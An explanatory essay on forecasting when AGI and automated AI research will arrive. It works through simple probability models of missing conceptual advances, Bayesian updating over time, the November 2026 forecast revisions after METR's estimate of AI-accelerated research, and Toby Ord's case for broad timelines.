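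Small changes in how the model treats ideas can move its dates by years. The forecasters' earlier model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, mistakenly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. Correcting this, and assuming less help from AI before it can do all the coding, made the forecast date for that milestone about two years later. With other changes, the new model's date was three to five years later than the old one's. The forecasters attribute more of this shift to better modelling than to new evidence.

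These equations have no separate term for a missing conceptual advance, so it enters the forecast through the adjustments that the forecasters later make by judgement. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range, leaving a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050.

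The model's starting point was also uncertain. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would.

### A simple model of missing advances

A forecaster can include missing advances directly with very little mathematics. Suppose AGI needs two, and that researchers can't start on the second until they have the first. Each has a discovery rate λ. The chance of having neither after t years is exp(−λt), and the chance of having exactly one is λt × exp(−λt), so

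chance of both within t years = 1 − exp(−λt) × (1 + λt)

If two advances must come one after the other, each with a constant discovery rate of 0.2 a year (a mean wait of five years), the chance of both within five years is 26%. Doubling both rates raises it to 59%.

The forecast also depends on whether one advance must come before the other. If different teams can look for both at the same time, the chance of finding both within five years at the original rate is 40%. If either one would be enough, the chance is 86%. Researchers also have to notice an advance, build it into a large system and train that system. If that takes a year after the second discovery, they have only four years to make both, and the 26% chance for discoveries made in sequence falls to 19%.

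Perhaps no advance is necessary. Suppose there is a 40% chance that existing ideas are enough, and that the computing power and engineering will be ready within five years in any case. The chance of AGI within five years is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.26 = 56%

or 76% with the doubled discovery rate. A reader who thinks there is only a 20% chance that existing ideas are enough would get 41% at the original rate. So the dispute between Amodei's camp and Hassabis's affects the forecast, but a large shift of opinion on it changes the answer by only 15 percentage points here.

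The calculation treats the supply of ideas and the supply of computing power as independent, but they are partly linked. A better method can reduce the computation that AGI requires, and more computation lets researchers test more methods. These links make ideas and computing power more likely to advance quickly together or slowly together, so the true range of dates is wider than separate estimates suggest.

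### Why uncertainty about the rate matters most

The next table gives the chance of finding every missing advance within five years, one after another.

| Mean wait for each advance | One missing | Two missing | Three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 2.5 years | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| 5 years | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 30 years | 15% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Adding a second missing advance makes little difference at the top of the table but a large difference at the bottom. The number of missing advances is probably small, since few people name more than two or three, but the evidence on discovery rates allows mean waits that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Narrowing down the discovery rate therefore improves the forecast more than counting the missing advances.

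It would be a mistake to deal with this by choosing a rate in the middle. Suppose AGI needs one advance, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the mean wait is one year or 30 years. The first case might be an extension of current methods that every company is working on, and the second an idea that hardly anyone is looking for. The chance that the advance arrives within five years is

½ × (1 − exp(−5)) + ½ × (1 − exp(−5/30)) = 57%

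and the chance that it takes more than 20 years is 26%.

Another forecaster could reach the same 57% with a single fixed rate of about 17% a year. That rate gives a mean wait of just under six years and only a 3% chance of waiting more than 20. The two forecasts give the same probability of a breakthrough within five years, but their probabilities of a wait longer than 20 years differ by a factor of eight.

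A single summary figure is also misleading here. With the two possible rates, the median wait is 2.5 years and the mean is 15.5 years, and a newspaper could truthfully report either as the forecast.

This kind of uncertainty can also link several advances. Suppose AGI needs two, each of which might be fast or slow in the way just described. If they are either both fast or both slow, perhaps because a mistake about how learning works would delay both, the chance that both arrive within five years is 49%. If each is fast or slow independently, the chance is 31%, because at least one is more likely to be slow.

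### Revising the forecast as years pass

When a forecaster knows the rate, a year without the advance doesn't change the mean remaining wait, but when two rates are possible, each such year makes the slow case more likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of seeing no advance by now in that case. After one year, that chance is 37% for the fast case and 97% for the slow one, so the probability of the slow case rises from 50% to 97/(37 + 97), or 72%.

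| Years without the advance | Chance that it is the slow case | Chance of arrival in the next five years | Mean remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 72% | 38% | 22 years |
| 2 | 87% | 26% | 26 years |
| 3 | 95% | 20% | 28 years |
| 5 | 99% | 16% | 30 years |

The forecast changes quickly at first. Someone who gave a probability of 57% in 2026 and 26% in 2028 would look inconsistent, but would have applied the same beliefs throughout. A forecaster who takes the fast case seriously has to lower the probability quickly if that case doesn't happen. A forecast date that keeps moving later can therefore come from a sound method as well as a bad one, although critics often treat it as proof of a bad one.

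Calendar years are a crude measure of how hard people have looked. Davidson's switch from years to effort matters more now that AI does some of the research. If AI agents do five years' worth of searching in one year and fail, that year counts as five years of failure, and the chance of the slow case rises to 99%. But 30 years' worth of searching would take only six. The faster search helps only if the agents are searching in the right area. A year in which a thousand teams improved existing models and nobody worked on the missing idea should hardly change the forecast.

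Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If companies keep half of such discoveries to themselves for at least the first year, a year without a public announcement raises the chance of the slow case from 50% to 59%, rather than to 72%. Outsiders should therefore revise their forecasts more slowly than people inside the companies.

Forecasters can update on research results as well as on the passage of time. A convincing small demonstration of continual learning would be stronger evidence for the fast case than any number of quiet months would be against it. The calculation is the same, but it uses the chance of seeing such a demonstration in each case instead of the chance of seeing nothing.

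### When the missing idea is already in print

The models described so far measure time from the discovery of the missing idea. If that idea is already in a paper that few people have read, as backpropagation was in the 1970s, researchers only need to recognize its importance.

Suppose a new discovery would take 20 years on average. The chance of having it within five years is 22%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has already published the idea, and that in this case somebody will notice and test it after two years on average. The chance within five years becomes

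0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 22% = 36%

The effect on the near future is larger in proportion. The chance of an arrival within one year rises from 5% to 12%.

An arrival of this kind would also be more abrupt, because computing budgets keep growing while an idea goes unread. At the recent rate of fourfold a year, training budgets five years after an idea's publication are about a thousand times larger than when it was published. Astral Codex Ten argues that new ideas could also be scaled up quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. A company willing to bet on a new method in 2030 could give it an enormous amount of computation almost at once. The post also suggests that if current methods stop improving, companies will spend a few months trying out existing proposals.

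That last suggestion probably understates the time it would take. LSTM and convolutional networks needed complementary ideas as well as researchers' attention, and some neglected methods run poorly on today's chips. Large-scale training can also reveal faults that small tests miss. But agents that are cheap to run and retest old papers would greatly shorten the wait for this kind of idea, even if they never invented anything. Outsiders would have little warning, because the last visible event before the breakthrough might be a paper from 2015.

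### The forecasts of November 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the shortest timelines from a group that shows its reasoning. It forecasts when AI will replace the best human AI researchers, a milestone it calls a Superhuman AI Researcher, and when AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks. All of the forecasters now think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

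The main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then tried several ways of projecting forward.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
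|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general ability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

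The best argument for this forecast is that it is based on a measurement of the key factor, AI's effect on the speed of AI research. People argued for years about whether AI could speed up this research, and METR has now estimated that it does. Most of the projections in the table assume no further acceleration from automation and still give dates in 2027 or 2028. Even if an essential idea is missing, AI that multiplies research effort may find it much sooner than humans would at their own pace. Davidson gave AGI only an 8% chance by 2036 five years before the METR report. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely.

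The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all project the same recent burst of progress, and several use data from the same company. If the burst came from something temporary, they would all be wrong. The model that produced the earliest date also gave the burst a probability under 4%. Choosing the runs that match the new observation is the correct way to update if the model is basically sound, but such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt that it is. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They also say that they wrote quickly and may have made mistakes.

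Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they cover the automation of AI research but not the step from there to beating experts at everything. Sceptics have long thought that this step depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields, and the report gives them no reason to change their minds. This is a strong objection to the 35–65% figure but a weak one to the forecast of automated AI research.

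The second objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress, so this gap alone would delay the milestones by less than two years. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

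Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up without a matching rise in computing power rules out the strictest view of computing as a bottleneck, but he allows that limited computing power could still slow progress later. Some methods may also show their value only in larger training runs than anyone has yet paid for, and extra research effort would do little to shorten the wait for them.

### The case for a broad distribution

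The philosopher Toby Ord argued the opposite earlier in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that people should spread their probability over a wide range. His own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives in three to 100 years and about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in less than five.

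He argues partly that well-informed people who have thought hard about the question give very different answers, so anyone with a narrow forecast must think nearly all of them are wrong. His other argument is that these people's own forecasts are broad. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

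The history of the AI Futures forecasts supports Ord's case. Improvements to the model in 2025 delayed its dates by three to five years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and the November revision was even larger. Good forecasters should update on new evidence, but revisions this large suggest that their ranges at each stage were too narrow, or that the next revision could be just as large in either direction.

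Expert disagreement is a weaker argument than Ord suggests once strong new evidence appears. Some of the people he cites formed their views before METR's report, and several have since changed them in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Ord, Patel's earlier median was 2032 for a less advanced milestone, AI that learns a job as easily as a person does. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics, so the experts haven't converged.

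A forecast can give AGI a high chance of arriving soon and still cover a wide range of dates. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AGI needs no new advance, and a 60% chance that it needs one with the two possible rates from the earlier example. If everything else is ready in time, the chance of AGI within five years is 74%, but there is still a 15% chance that it takes more than 20 years. Lifland and his colleagues could likewise be right about 2027, but their forecast would still need a long tail for the cases in which 2027 passes without success.

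They do disagree with Ord about the next year. If he gave 10% to the first three years, he presumably gave no more than about 5% to the period before 2028. Raising that to the new forecast of 35–65% would require evidence 10 to 35 times as likely if such AI arrives before 2028 as if it doesn't. METR's finding is hardly that strong, because we would also see faster progress on well-specified tasks if AI had become very good at incremental research but a missing idea, or slow learning outside AI research, still stood in the way. If the finding is five times as likely given arrival before 2028, which seems generous but defensible, the probability rises from 5% to 21%.

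A reader who trusts both sides equally might average their estimates, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 5% and 50% is about 28%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Epoch AI did to combine experts' judgements, gives about 19%.

The spread of a forecast matters more for planning than its average. Ord notes that a book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his forecast it has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, which leaves about 80% of its expected value. If the forecast instead uses the two possible rates and one necessary advance, the chance of coming too late rises to 57%. That is a good reason to favour quicker projects, but a five-year project would still be worth doing if it promised two and a half times as much value as the best quick one.
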